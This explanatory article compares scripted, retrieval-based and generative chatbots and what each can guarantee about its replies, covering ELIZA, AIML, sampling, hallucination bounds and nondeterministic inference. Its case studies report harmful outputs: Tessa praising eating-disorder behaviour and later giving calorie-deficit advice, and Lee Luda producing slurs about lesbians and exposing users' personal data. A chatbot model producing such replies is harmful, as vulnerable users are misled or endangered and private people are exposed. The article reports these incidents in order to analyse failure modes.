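# Knowledge-base and neural response generation in chatbots: what each can guarantee about the reply

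## What does it mean to answer from a knowledge base or from a neural network?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. It can take its replies from a knowledge base, which is a store of replies, facts, rules or documents that people can read and edit. It can also compose them with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted using many examples. The neural networks that write chatbot replies today are language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Rule-based chatbots date from the 1960s, while chatbots built on language models became popular in the 2020s.

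The choice affects how far the operator can dictate what the chatbot says, trace a reply to its source, and know beforehand what the chatbot will assert. The operator is the organisation that runs the chatbot and is responsible for its replies.

Suppose a clothes shop's policy reads "Returns are accepted within 30 days with a receipt", and a customer writes that she bought a coat 40 days ago and asks whether she can return it. A wrong reply is easy to spot in a case this simple, and different kinds of chatbot make different mistakes on it.

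### Three steps in one turn

A chatbot has to interpret the customer's message (she wants to return a coat after 40 days), decide what to say (the return period is over) and word the reply. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Serban, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) puts a "state tracker" between the first two steps. In its example of a chatbot for train times, the tracker keeps slots for the departure city, arrival city and departure time. The chatbot uses the estimated contents of these slots to decide whether to give a time or ask the traveller to repeat a city.

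Either explicit rules or a neural network can do any of these steps. To interpret messages, a programmer can list keywords or train a classifier on messages that people have labelled with the customer's intention. To decide what to do next, the programmer can write a rule such as "If the departure city is missing, ask for it", or train a classifier to learn much the same mapping from example conversations. To word the reply, the programmer can write a sentence with blanks to fill in, or use a language model to generate a new one.

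Real systems therefore lie on a range. *Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021), a doctoral thesis on controlling neural chatbots, describes the decision-making module as usually a set of programmed rules, even though statistical methods had spread through the modules around it. At the neural end of the range are end-to-end systems, in which a single network takes in the conversation and produces a reply, with no separate modules to inspect. A chatbot that recognises the customer's intention with a neural classifier and then answers from a template falls in between, so the labels "rule-based" and "neural" are informative only when applied to a particular step.

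What a chatbot can assert depends most on the step that produces the wording of its reply. If that step takes the text from a knowledge base, a neural network used earlier can choose the wrong entry but cannot invent a new one.

### Replies from a store

Weizenbaum (1966) described the oldest method in *ELIZA*, a paper about a program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA scans the message for keywords and uses the one with the highest rank. Each keyword has patterns to match against the message. The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME) matches any number of words, then "you", then any number of words, then "me". It splits the sentence "It seems that you hate me" into four parts, and the third is "hate". The reply rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). ELIZA replaces the 3 with the third part and prints "What makes you think I hate you". If the message contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a remark without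 content or, under some conditions, returns to something the user said earlier.

Weizenbaum kept the patterns and reply rules in a file called the script, separate from the program, so that anyone could replace it. Scripts in Welsh and German already existed when he published. Such a system can also reproduce its replies decades later. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the restored original code, run on the 1966 script with typing errors corrected, reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

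Later rule languages kept the idea but made the scripts far larger. Artificial Intelligence Markup Language (AIML) stores pairs of a pattern and a reply. *Basic Components of AIML*, in McNeal and Newyear's guide for libraries, gives the pattern WHAT ARE YOUR HOURS and the reply "We are open from nine to five, Monday through Friday." The software strips punctuation and converts the message to capitals before it looks for a match, and an asterisk in a pattern stands for any words. The asterisk saves a great deal of writing, but it can also match the wrong questions. A pattern with an asterisk on each side of EBOOKS correctly answers "Do you have ebooks at the library?" with "We do not currently offer ebooks." Someone who asks for the average price of ebooks on websites gets the same reply, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

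Writing enough pairs takes years. Wallace reports in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E* that his AIML chatbot, A.L.I.C.E., had about 41,000 pairs, compared with roughly 200 in the original ELIZA. The software logged messages that found no full match, and a person then wrote replies for them, starting with the most common. Wallace was trying to increase the share of users' messages for which the chatbot had a suitable reply, which can be called its coverage.

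ChatScript, another rule language, gives the author finer tools for the same job. *Making it Real* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2013) starts with a rule that replies "That is sweet of you" whenever "I", "love" and "you" occur in that order. The rule also fires on "I love steak and I hate you". Allowing at most two words in each gap fixes this, but the rule still fires on "I do not love you", so the author has to add a condition that excludes "not". Wilcox and Wilcox describe a constant trade-off between patterns so general that they match the wrong messages and patterns so specific that they miss the right ones. Every fix is visible in the script, though, and the script's author can say exactly what it changes.

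A retrieval-based chatbot scores every entry in a stored collection by how well it fits the conversation and returns the highest-scoring one, without using hand-written patterns. Serban and colleagues describe the usual technique, which turns the conversation and the candidate replies into points in a common space and measures how close they are. The points can come from weighted word counts or from a neural network. Suppose the shop has stored its returns policy, opening hours and delivery charges, and a customer asks, "Can I bring this jumper back?" A scorer that counts words may well miss the policy because the question shares no useful word with it, while a network trained on conversations may place "bring back" close to "returns". With either scorer, the customer receives a stored sentence.

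The last of the older methods fills a template with facts from a database. In an example from Serban and colleagues, the template reads "The requested train leaves city X at time Y", and the program looks up X and Y. If an operator corrects a departure time in the database, every later reply that uses it is also corrected. The method can produce a huge number of sentences, but each consists of approved wording and values that someone can look up.

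### Replies written token by token

A language model has no list of replies to choose from. Its training, in the summary of Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, consists of learning to guess the next word. To produce a reply, the network takes in the conversation and whatever it has already generated of its answer, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If x stands for the conversation so far and y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of the reply, then the probability of the whole reply is a product:

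P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the reply gets longer. If each of 20 tokens in a particular reply has a probability of 0.95, the whole reply has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The customer will therefore see some other text nearly two times in three. That text will often be a harmless paraphrase, but sometimes it will make a different claim.

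The reply depends heavily on how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Pure sampling draws from all tokens in proportion to their probabilities, while nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, whose combined probability reaches a set threshold such as 90%. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* show how each method might continue "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding gives "the capital of France", nucleus sampling gives "known for its stunning architecture", and pure sampling gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". The last example is exaggerated, but pure sampling does sometimes pick unlikely tokens because it doesn't exclude them.

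Sampling also has a setting called temperature, written T. The network first gives each token w a score s(w), and the program turns scores into probabilities with the formula

P(w) = e^(s(w)/T) / Σ e^(s(v)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, explain the effect: a temperature below 1 moves probability towards frequent tokens, and one above 1 moves it towards rare ones. Very uneven probabilities make for repetitive text, very even ones for incoherent text.

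Suppose the shop's chatbot is about to write the first word of its answer about the coat and has only two candidates, "Unfortunately" with probability 0.90 and "Yes" with probability 0.10. At T = 2, the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.25. At T = 0.5, it falls to about 0.012, or one reply in eighty. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. A low temperature makes replies more repeatable but does not make them more accurate. If the network had wrongly given "Yes" the higher probability, lowering the temperature would have made that mistake more frequent.

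Neural networks can also follow rules. Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024), in *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, worked out how a transformer, the network design behind current language models, could carry out the whole ELIZA procedure. They then trained transformers from scratch on artificial ELIZA conversations, without supplying the rules. The networks soon chose the right rule almost every time, except when a message matched no pattern. They were less reliable at applying the rule, and their accuracy fell as they had to copy more of the user's words. They tended to find the next word to copy by matching the few words just before it, which fails when the user has repeated a phrase. A programmer could correct such a fault in ELIZA by editing its code, but Friedman and colleagues had to infer the fault from experiments because the copying procedure existed only in the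 network's weights.

### The coat, answered twice

In a scripted chatbot, someone wrote every reply beforehand, and rules or a classifier choose among them. The simplest version for the shop has one relevant rule, which sends the policy if the message contains "return" or "refund". The customer reads "Returns are accepted within 30 days with a receipt" and has to work out for herself whether she is still within the 30 days. A more careful author adds a rule that finds the number in front of "days ago" and, if it is larger than 30, sends "Your purchase is outside our 30-day return period." That is a better answer, but a customer who writes "I got this coat last month, can it go back?" triggers neither rule and gets the default reply.

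A language model that receives only the customer's message can't access the shop's policy. Its weights reflect the policies of many other shops, and it may fluently offer her a 60-day return period that this shop has never had. The operator can insert the policy text before the message. If a search step finds the right text to insert, the method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). With the policy text supplied, a capable model will most likely write something like "I'm sorry, but your coat is past our 30-day return period", and it will handle questions worded in ways that no script author foresaw.

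It may also add "but we can offer you store credit". This is usually called hallucination, a term that covers both generated statements that are false and generated statements that the supplied source does not support. The offer of credit is unsupported because the policy does not mention it. Whether the offer is also false depends on what the shop actually does.

### Control, auditability and foreseeability

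Control is the operator's ability to make a chatbot say something specific, or stop it from saying it, without changing the rest of its behaviour. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days, the owner of the scripted chatbot edits the two stored sentences that mention 30 days and the number in the comparison rule. In 2021, Madotto found that such local changes were hard to make in end-to-end networks. A developer could add a new subject to a modular system by writing more rules and functions, but the network had to be retrained on all its subjects together. Operators can now steer a language model with written instructions placed before the conversation. This is much quicker, but an instruction only makes some replies more likely and others less likely.

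A chatbot is auditable to the extent that a person can trace a reply it has already given to the entry, rule or document behind it and check whether that source justified the reply. Its replies are foreseeable to the extent that someone can say in advance, without simply running the program, what it will assert in response to a given message or class of messages.

A chatbot can have one of these properties and lack another. A retrieval-based chatbot with a neural scorer is easy to audit because anyone can trace its reply to a stored entry, but it may be very hard to predict which entry an unusual message will retrieve. A language model with greedy decoding should be repeatable, returning the same reply to the same input every time on unchanged software, but it isn't foreseeable, since nobody knows its reply to a new message until the model has produced it.

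### Guarantees and test records

A guarantee is a statement that holds for every reply, or for a stated share of replies, under stated assumptions. Four kinds are relevant to chatbots, and operators who ask for "a guarantee" often have not decided which one they want.

| Kind of guarantee | What it assures | What can still go wrong with the coat |
|---|---|---|
| Closed reply set | Every reply is on a finite list that a person can read in full. | The chatbot sends the opening hours. |
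| Provenance | Every reply comes with a correct record of the stored entry or document it came from. | The reply points to the returns policy and misreports it. |
| Entailment | Every claim in the reply must be true if the source is true. | The policy on file is last year's. |
| Statistical bound | The share of bad replies stays below a stated figure, at a stated level of confidence, for messages like those in the sample. | This customer gets one of the bad replies. |

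ELIZA is simple, but it does not have a closed reply set, because its replies can repeat the user's own words. Someone could list its reply rules, but not every reply it might print.

Read strictly, the policy "Returns are accepted within 30 days with a receipt" does not cover a return on day 40. The reply "We cannot take the coat back" follows only if the policy lists every case in which the shop accepts returns. Most people assume that it does without noticing. An operator who wants an entailment guarantee has to write that assumption into the source or state it alongside.

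A record of passed tests is weaker than any of these. It shows that the chatbot gave acceptable replies to those messages on that occasion, but it is not by itself evidence of how the chatbot will answer the next one. Whether the testers can estimate the error rate from it depends on how they chose the messages. Suppose a chatbot answers 300 messages without an error. If the testers drew them at random from the messages customers send, they can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, because a chatbot with an error rate of 1% or more would answer 300 such messages without an error less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). This holds as long as customers keep sending the same sort of messages and nobody changes the chatbot. If the developers made up the 300 messages themselves, the result doesn't support any estimate of the error rate among real customers.

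## What can be known in advance about a chatbot that says only what was written for it?

Testing a chatbot on a sample of messages shows roughly how often it goes wrong. With a closed reply set, someone can also read every reply before the first customer arrives and learn, without testing, what the chatbot will never say. Suppose the clothes shop's chatbot has 400 stored replies and none of them mentions store credit. Then it will never offer a customer store credit, whatever she asks.

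The same reasoning covers any property that a reader can check from the text of a reply alone, such as naming no prices or recommending no medicines. If every entry on the list has the property, every reply will have it too. This assumes that the software sends only entries from the list, that the entries have no blanks for the software to fill in, and that the list in use is the one that someone checked.

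A written list of replies also lets an editor approve each one, record its author and date, and keep the old version when the wording changes. If a customer complains in June about something the chatbot told her in March, the operator can look up the March wording and ask its author about it.

### Woebot's writers and clinicians

Woebot, a mental health chatbot launched in 2017, worked this way. Its maker, Woebot Health, states that its own writers composed everything Woebot said and that its clinicians reviewed it. For programmes meant for clinical use, the company also rated the lines for "treatment fidelity", or how closely the interactions as a whole resembled the best evidence-based treatment. A Woebot Health leaflet (2024) adds that the writers were trained in methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. According to CBS News' *Can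 AI help fill the therapist shortage?*, the writers revised questions and answers in weekly video meetings, and programmers then turned the conversations into code.

Users could type freely, so Woebot needed software to choose the right conversation for them. Some classifiers sorted messages into categories such as sleep problems or money worries. Others checked for messages that strayed from the question or suggested that the user might be in danger. In the leaflet's example, a user worries that her coworkers don't like her, and Woebot asks whether she is dealing with stress or anxiety and a relationship problem. This is a simple safeguard, since a user can reject a wrong category before the wrong conversation starts.

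*AI at Woebot Health* (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023) explains that language models also did some of the sorting, but Woebot Health's public products showed users only text that people had written. The company used generated replies only in supervised research studies. Gallagher and Srinivasan also stress documenting and versioning the models. This is easy to overlook when the replies are fixed, but a new classifier can change which approved reply a user receives.

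Jon LaPook, the chief medical correspondent of CBS News, posed as a depressed Woebot user and deliberately got an idiom wrong. Woebot offered him specialised helplines when he wrote that he couldn't do anything about it now and would "jump that bridge when I come to it", but not when he wrote only the part about jumping. If the company followed its own process, a clinician had reviewed every sentence he could have received, but whether he saw the helplines depended on the classifier.

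### Four hundred replies, ten trillion sequences

A reviewer who spends half a minute on each of the shop's 400 replies finishes in under three and a half hours. Reading the conversations is another matter. Five turns, with any of the 400 replies possible at each, allow

400⁵ = 10,240,000,000,000

sequences, or about 10 trillion. At one second per sequence, reading them would take more than 300,000 years, and this counts only the chatbot's side. Customers can type anything, so nobody can list all the pairs of message and reply that might occur. The reviewer has approved each sentence by itself. "Yes, that's fine" looks harmless on a list and can be a disaster after the wrong question.

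Authors can limit the possible sequences of replies with a dialogue flow, a programmed sequence of questions, conditions and actions. If every conversation opens with the same reply and each reply can lead to only three others, five turns allow 3⁴ = 81 sequences, which a reviewer can read in an afternoon. If customers also answer by pressing buttons, the reviewer can read every possible conversation in full and check that each reply fits what came before it. But with buttons, customers can say only what the author thought of.

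Once customers type freely, a chatbot with a fully approved list can still fail them in several ways:

- The entry is false or out of date. The shop moved to a 60-day return period in January, and nobody edited the reply that says 30.
- The software picks the wrong entry. A customer asks when the courier will return with her parcel and receives the returns policy.
- The reply is true and misleads her anyway. On a Saturday, 29 days after buying a coat, a customer asks whether she can bring it back tomorrow. "Returns are accepted within 30 days with a receipt" sounds like a yes, but the shop doesn't open on Sundays.
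- No entry suits the message. A customer asks about an allergen in the dye, nobody has written anything about dyes, and she gets the default reply.

A reader who knows the facts will find the false entries by reading through the list. The other failures appear only in conversations, so evidence about them has to come from transcripts.

### Tessa as its designers built it

The chatbot Tessa delivered Body Positive, an introduction and eight conversations meant to prevent eating disorders in at-risk women aged 18 to 30. Clinical researchers wrote the conversations, and the company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software. The replies were prewritten, apart from a blank for the user's name. An algorithm helped choose among them by judging whether a user's answer was positive, negative or uncertain.

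*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports on 2,409 people who sent the chatbot Tessa 52,129 messages between September 2019 and May 2020. The researchers also reviewed about 105,000 messages that Tessa sent. Seven of the researchers divided the transcripts among themselves and brought anything that looked wrong to the whole team.

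In its worst replies, Tessa praised users for harmful answers, because its authors had written the praise for the answers they hoped to get. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence. Another user, asked for a small healthy-eating goal, wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested taking a moment for a pat on the back.

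They replaced most of it with neutral wording. If a user set not eating as a goal, the chatbot would now thank them for taking the time to think about it. This reply no longer rewards the goal, but Chan and colleagues concede that it doesn't address the goal either. A reply written to be safe after every possible message can't be very specific to any of them. A reporter for Scientific American found the same limit in Woebot, which responded in much the same way whatever the worry was.

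Several of the paper's examples are wrong matches. When Tessa invited users to post an unretouched photo of themselves, it took the answer "No, sorry" for a yes and congratulated the user. Another user wrote about "only hurting myself with these conversations", meaning conversations that run down people's bodies. The phrase set off a crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts. The exchange looped for ten more lines until the user wrote "I broke the bot" and left for good. The module went off nine times during the study. The team kept it running because it might catch a real crisis, and accepted that there could be more false alarms. But they switched off other trigger phrases, such as "change the subject", which the software had treated as a command when one user typed it as a sensible answer.

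Some replies fitted the expected answer but misled users who gave a different one. Tessa asked whether users could think of attractive, happy people who were not thin. After a plain "no", the reply "This is a common misinterpretation" made sense. A user who had written a longer objection could easily read it as a judgment on her argument. The authors rewrote the reply to spell out which belief they meant. Other questions had no scripted reply. When Tessa asked users to commit to "NO FAT TALK" and one asked what that was, the script had no explanation of the term.

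Software faults also did damage. After the team added a reminder for users who had not entered an identification number, some people could no longer stop the messages. When one user confirmed that she wanted no further contact, Tessa acknowledged this but later messaged her again. The acknowledgement was an approved sentence, but a bug elsewhere in the program had made it false.

The study gives no error rate. The reviewers relied on their own judgement, did not measure how far they agreed with one another, and published examples without counting the errors of each type. They spent at most 60 hours reading more than 150,000 lines, or about a second and a half per line. From 10 March 2020, after many repairs, they went through 26,305 lines of user comments and found only several minor errors. This is good evidence against glaring failures but weaker evidence against subtle ones. Chan and colleagues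 also write that errors increase exponentially as conversations get longer. The number of possible sequences does grow exponentially, but they did not measure whether errors do.

Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue from one of these exchanges that Tessa was not truly rule-based. A user had written that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The inference seems mistaken, because an entirely scripted chatbot can reply this badly. That sentence was the standard reply at that point, whatever the user wrote, and Chan and colleagues list the algorithm for judging tone among the remedies for the problem.

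### Tessa after the upgrade

Sharp and colleagues' warning that results for one version of a chatbot may not hold after an upgrade is better supported. According to WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023), the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had offered Tessa for free since February 2022. Cass upgraded its systems that year. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used a generative model and could therefore compose new replies.

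In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. It soon told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. CBS News reports that it also suggested measuring her body composition with a skinfold caliper. NEDA announced on 30 May that it had taken Tessa down, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent NEDA her screenshots.

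Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who had helped lead the design, said the original Tessa could not go off the rails because her team had programmed all of its responses in advance. The team's transcripts show that prewritten replies could still go badly wrong, but the original Tessa could not have sent a calorie target that nobody had written. Fitzsimmons-Craft thought generative features were the most likely cause of the harmful messages, and said Cass had told her the messages appeared when people pushed the question-and-answer feature. Rauws acknowledged that the same feature had produced an answer outside NEDA's guidelines earlier that year. A generated answer is therefore the likely source of the weight-loss advice, although the evidence is statements by the people involved, not a software log.

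Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract, while NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told the charity about it and that she would not have approved it. Part of the trouble was that the researchers had reviewed the replies, Cass ran the software, and NEDA put its name on the chatbot.

The researchers reviewed a version of Tessa whose replies people had written in advance. When Cass added a component that wrote its own replies, the old scripts may not have changed, but nobody could tell from them what Tessa might say. To keep the guarantee, an operator has to repeat the review after every change to the list of replies or the software that sends them, and needs a contract that bars the supplier from making such changes without notice.

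An earlier complaint is harder to sort out. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, received a message from Tessa that urged her to choose healthy snacks over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Rauws said that this was scripted language and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it and said that it was not part of the program they designed. Both could be right, because even during the original study Tessa could send sentences from X2AI's wider platform, including the crisis module's questions, so someone outside the research team may have scripted the advice about snacks. If someone had kept a dated list of replies and their authors, which is easy to do with a closed reply set, it would settle the matter quickly. Michigan Public mentions no such list in its account of the dispute.

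### Lee Luda's hundred million replies

Tessa appears to have gone wrong in May 2023 by sending text that was not on its list. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, chose its replies from a list, but nobody had read the list, and it went wrong too. The startup Scatter Lab launched Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Luda selected its replies from a database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent on KakaoTalk, a messaging app. Scatter Lab had collected KakaoTalk messages through two of its other apps, one of which analysed couples' chats for signs of affection.

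More than 750,000 people used Scatter Lab's chatbot Luda in less than a month. Luda answered questions about lesbians with words such as "disgusting" and "creepy" (Buaeri, *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*). Its answers also contained names, addresses and bank account numbers of app users (Kim, 2021, *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*). Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021.

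Luda's 100 million replies could in principle be known in advance, just as the shop's 400 could. A reader who spent five seconds on each message and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 70 years. Seventy readers could have finished in a year, but this would have been expensive and would have meant prying into a vast number of private chats. Scatter Lab relied on keywords instead. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told 채 (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that the company had run a pilot with some 2,000 people for about six months and banned Luda from using the biased and violent words it found. This was not enough for the 820,000 people who eventually talked to Luda, probably because the database was so large. If one stored message in a thousand was unacceptable, the database held 100,000 of them, and a filter that caught 99% would have left 1,000.

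Reading every message would not have solved the problem either. The word "creepy" may well have described a horror film in the original chat, and no reviewer would have removed it. It became an insult when Luda used it to answer a question about lesbians. Kim made much the same point about the sentence "I don't like that person", which is discriminatory only in some contexts.

Even Luda's replies could be traced to a source, at least in principle, because each one matched a stored message. But that message came from a private person who had never agreed to write lines for a chatbot. Traceability meant that a professional had taken responsibility for what Woebot told its users, but it also meant that someone might recognise the women whose messages Luda repeated.

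Scatter Lab said that it had removed names and numbers from the data, and Kim claimed that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". But in April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found eight violations of the data protection law and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $92,900. The company had used 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people to train its algorithms without deleting or encrypting their names, phone numbers and addresses. Those people had accepted terms that mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission did not regard this as explicit consent to building a chatbot. According to *개인정보보호위원회의 '이루다' 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), a briefing by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the commission also objected to the store of replies itself, because Scatter Lab had not pseudonymised the messages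 in it.

The penalties were for misusing personal data, not for the insults. In June 2025, a Seoul court awarded the plaintiffs in a civil case over the same data up to 400,000 won each. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab had decided to discard the database and the model trained on it. The version of Luda released in October 2022 wrote its replies with a language model. Lee, in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, describes a block that kept it from sending sentences written by people. This reversed the rule of a closed reply set, which lets a chatbot send only stored sentences. A block on exact sentences doesn't stop a model from rewording a private fact, so the company also pseudonymised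 the personal information in the training data.

Scatter Lab kept a short list of fixed replies for the messages that worried it most. When a user attacks a minority, for instance, Luda can answer "Isn't that a prejudice?", one of the preset lines that Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* describes. For everything else, the company reported that it judged 99.56% of a random sample of the new Luda's replies to be safe, against a target of 99%. Lee gives neither the size of the sample nor the definition of "safe". If the figure is right, about one reply in 230 was unsafe, and nobody could have read those replies before Luda sent them.

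## What can be known in advance about a reply that a neural network generates?

A reviewer can read 400 stored replies in an afternoon, but nobody could even list the replies open to a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of strings exactly 50 tokens long is

100,000⁵⁰ = (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

Most possible 50-token strings are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves too many to check in advance. If only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would be 10⁵⁰ sensible strings.

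Each of these strings has a positive probability, because the formula that turns scores into token probabilities never gives exactly zero, however low the score. It follows that the model will hallucinate with positive probability, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. This would hardly matter if the probability were tiny, so they then ask how large it has to be.

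Training and written instructions only shift the tokens' scores. At a temperature of 1, lowering a token's score by 10 divides its odds by about 22,000 but does not bring them to zero. Suppose the clothes shop's model offers store credit in one of every 20 replies about late returns, and the instruction "Never offer store credit" cuts this to one in 10,000. If the shop answers 200,000 such messages a year, it should still expect about 20 offers.

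Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling discard tokens, which rules out some replies to a given message. But which tokens they discard depends on the probabilities the network has just computed, so a reply they rule out after one message may be the most probable reply to the next. To exclude a phrase after every message, the operator needs constrained decoding, in which at each step a separate program blocks any token that would break a fixed rule.

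### One question, a thousand times

On ordinary servers, the same message often produces different replies even with greedy decoding, which should make the reply the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test on Qwen3-235B, a language model that anyone can download. The researchers set the temperature to zero and sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

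All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. They first differed at his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but each token depends on the ones before it, so a harmless difference early in a reply can lead to a different claim later.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can decide which one ranks first.

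The order of the calculations behind a reply can change because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects how the software splits up its sums. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are writing at the time, although none of their text reaches her. A common explanation for the changing order is that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this for text generation, because the operations involved normally give identical results when repeated on identical input.

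The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After researchers rewrote three kinds of operation this way, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate trial on a smaller model, the change increased the time needed to generate 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens from 26 seconds to 42, though the researchers had not put much work into optimising the code. An operator who uses standard software should log every reply, since sending a disputed message again may not reproduce what the customer saw.

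### Why a repeatable model still has to be run

If the shop accepts the slower software and never changes the model, it can run 10,000 likely messages, read the replies and rely on getting the same ones again. This covers only those exact messages with exactly the same conversation before them. If a customer adds "please", the network receives a new input, and the shop has to run it to find out the reply. Nobody yet has a general way to predict a reply without doing the billions of multiplications that produce it, even by inspecting the weights.

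A model that solves a problem in one setting may not solve it in a slightly different one. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* with eight kinds of travel question, such as ticket prices, opening hours and walking routes. They posed each problem once by itself and once as the latest message in a conversation with a travel assistant, with the same data available both times. All eight models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, did worse in the conversation.

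In an example from Kartáč and colleagues, a traveller wants the last train that will reach London before sunset, and the instructions put sunset at 19:57. Asked in isolation, the model correctly picked the 17:59. In the conversation, it picked the 19:59, gave sunset as 21:20 and said the train would arrive at 21:27, which is too late even by its own incorrect sunset time. The researchers trace most of the gap in accuracy between the two settings to the conversation having several turns, and some of it to the assistant's role and the instructions for using search tools. Another language model extracted the answers for scoring. People who checked its work found it was right about 95% to 99% of the time, and the researchers corrected for its errors, so the scoring is unlikely to explain the gap. A good score on single questions is therefore a poor predictor of how a chatbot will answer the same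 questions five turns into a conversation, though the models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better.

### A fifth of the birthdays

It may be possible to predict what share of replies will be false, even if nobody can predict a particular reply. Kalai and Vempala derived a lower limit on this share for base models. A base model is a network that has completed only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then turns it into an assistant.

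Nobody can work out an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, from other facts. Suppose every birthday in the training text is correct, and a fifth of the birthday statements concern people whose birthday appears there only once. A statistical rule due to Alan Turing gives that fifth as the estimated chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be missing from the training text. If the model reproduces the frequencies of its source, about a fifth of the birthdays it states will also be new. Almost all of these will be false, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing in the training text helps to tell them apart.

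To infer the model's frequencies from the source's, we must assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to generated statements. If a model is calibrated, the statements it generates with a given probability should, on average, occur in real text with the same probability. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of the text.

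Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach the same result by comparing generation with classification. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take it. An item counts as accepted if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

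share of errors when generating ≥ 2 × share of mistakes in the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training source.

The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if the model accepts it, the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. If the model instead rejects valid statements, calibration requires the total probability it gives to statements below the threshold to match their share of real text. Valid statements can account for very little of that probability, since the model gives each one at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

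The limit can be very close to the actual error rate, as the example of one stranger's birthday shows. A model with no information about her gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 0.9973. The actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.9973.

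Real chatbots answer questions and can decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues extended the result to both. If s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E the number of wrong answers to each question and N the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

share of errors ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

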